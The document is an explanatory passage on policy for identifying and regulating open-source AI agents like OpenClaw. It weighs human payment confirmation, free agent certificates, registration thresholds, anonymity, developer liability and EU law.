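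Asking for a human's approval looks more promising than trying to detect agents. If a bank makes customers confirm every large payment on a separate device, it doesn't need to know whether software filled in the form. But the agent must not be able to give the confirmation itself, so a code sent by text message is no protection if the agent can read the customer's messages.

A strict rule requiring trusted deployers would also hurt honest people. If every bank accepted only agents from approved companies, a customer who runs OpenClaw would have to abandon it, however carefully they had set it up. Chan and colleagues worry that approved companies might log far too much, or offer nothing suitable for someone who needs an agent in a less widely spoken language. More people would then depend on the same few companies, so one company's failure would do more damage.

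### Free certificates and lighter rules

To avoid this, Chan and colleagues suggest letting people attach identifiers to their own agents. They base the idea on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free certificates for secure connections. Before it existed, many small sites had no certificate because of the cost and paperwork. Let's Encrypt automatically checks that the applicant controls the web address and issues the certificate within minutes.

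An equivalent of Let's Encrypt for agents could let the customer's copy of OpenClaw request its own certificate during installation. This would cost almost nothing, and the customer could keep using whichever model they liked. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, not that they are honest, and scam websites use its certificates too. If anyone could get a free certificate without giving a name, a guesthouse could use it to recognise a particular agent, but wouldn't know whom to sue over six unpaid rooms. If the guesthouse blocked the agent, the agent's owner could get another certificate a minute later.

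A certificate linked to a verified person would solve this, but it would cost more and remove the user's anonymity, so it makes sense only when a lot is at stake.

Chan and colleagues similarly suggest requiring identifiers only for high-risk tools, such as scientific services that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. A laboratory that makes DNA to order has good reason to know who is behind an agent, while a site that sells train tickets usually doesn't. They would also consider applying the rules to business use before personal use, perhaps only to businesses above a certain size.

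Their remaining suggestion is to give people credit for compliance if someone sues them. US health-privacy law already works a little like this, because regulators can consider an organisation's security practices when setting fines. If the customer's agent double-booked a hotel, a court could be more lenient because the customer had kept a log and used an identifier. Like the legal protections in Werbach's plan, this would mostly appeal to companies that expect lawsuits, and would probably have little effect on how people run agents at home.

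### What the builders could object to

In its launch statement, the OpenClaw Foundation promises "Your agent, your machine, your rules." The statement doesn't discuss registers or licences. The foundation has convened a council on agent identity, so its founders evidently don't oppose identifiers in principle. But a compulsory scheme would conflict with that promise and raise four difficulties for people who write or run open-source agents.

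One objection is the fixed cost of registration and assessment. Steinberger made OpenClaw because it annoyed him that it didn't exist. If he had needed to register it and pay for an assessment before sharing it, he might have kept it to himself. OpenClaw's foundation could afford a €5,000 assessment today, but the developers of thousands of small projects that hardly anyone uses could not.

A size threshold is a good reply if it is based on how many people the person or firm running the agent serves, or how much they may spend. These are easier to measure than the number of copies, which developers can't reliably count because other people can distribute their own versions. The travel firm might then have to register, but its former customer wouldn't. The threshold shouldn't apply to the most dangerous tools, though, because one person with a single agent could still order a pathogen.

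The loss of anonymity is a stronger objection. The foundation says that a personal AI should answer "to you and you alone", and a list of everyone who runs one would be a list of people who chose to keep their data away from large companies. Registering an agent that sorts photographs at home would serve no purpose, because the agent deals with nobody but its owner. When an agent pays by card, the bank already knows its owner's name. Registration would therefore add most for agents between these two cases, such as those that contact strangers or make reservations without paying. Holding the owner's name in escrow, as Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu suggest, would cover those agents without a public list.

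The builders can also reasonably refuse responsibility for what strangers do with their code. The MIT licence disclaims the authors' liability for any claim arising from the software. An injured outsider never agreed to the licence, so it doesn't settle whether the authors are liable to them. But the disclaimer reflects how open source works, since Steinberger can't see or stop the copy on the customer's laptop. If he were liable for every copy, he would be safest publishing nothing.

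Lawmakers could put most duties on whoever runs the agent. The EU's AI Act already does this in part. It largely exempts free and open-source systems unless they fall under its rules on banned uses, high-risk uses or uses that must be disclosed, and it does not impose a deployer's duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The customer planning a holiday would have no duties, while an employer that used OpenClaw to rank job applicants would have them from December 2027.

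Developers should still have some duties, because they choose the default settings. Probably few of the people running the 135,000 exposed copies wanted strangers to reach their agents. One decision by OpenClaw's developers about permissions or log storage affects more users than official advice does. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties begin in December 2027, places limited duties on organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use. They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, who can't fine them. The OpenClaw Foundation could probably manage similar duties for agents, such as providing safe defaults and a log that survives a restart. A marketplace like ClawHub could also check who publishes skills that handle passwords or money.

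The last difficulty is evasion, and nobody has a complete answer to it. A scammer can delete the identifier from the code, run an open-weight model at home, pay with a stolen card and fill in web forms as a person would. No cloud company would see the agent running, the bank would see what looked like an ordinary customer, and the agent would never appear in the register. Chan and colleagues accept that voluntary standards might not make malicious use visible. A compulsory register would have much the same gap, and its paperwork would fall on honest hobbyists. Banks would still have to catch the scammer through the stolen card, and the police by tracing the money, as they do when no agent is involved.

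However, most of the documented trouble with OpenClaw came from careless settings, software faults and malicious skills, and the people running it were often the victims. A register might help them as car registration helps with a recall, since an authority could write to everyone running a dangerous version. But OpenClaw could display the same warning on users' screens without collecting their names.
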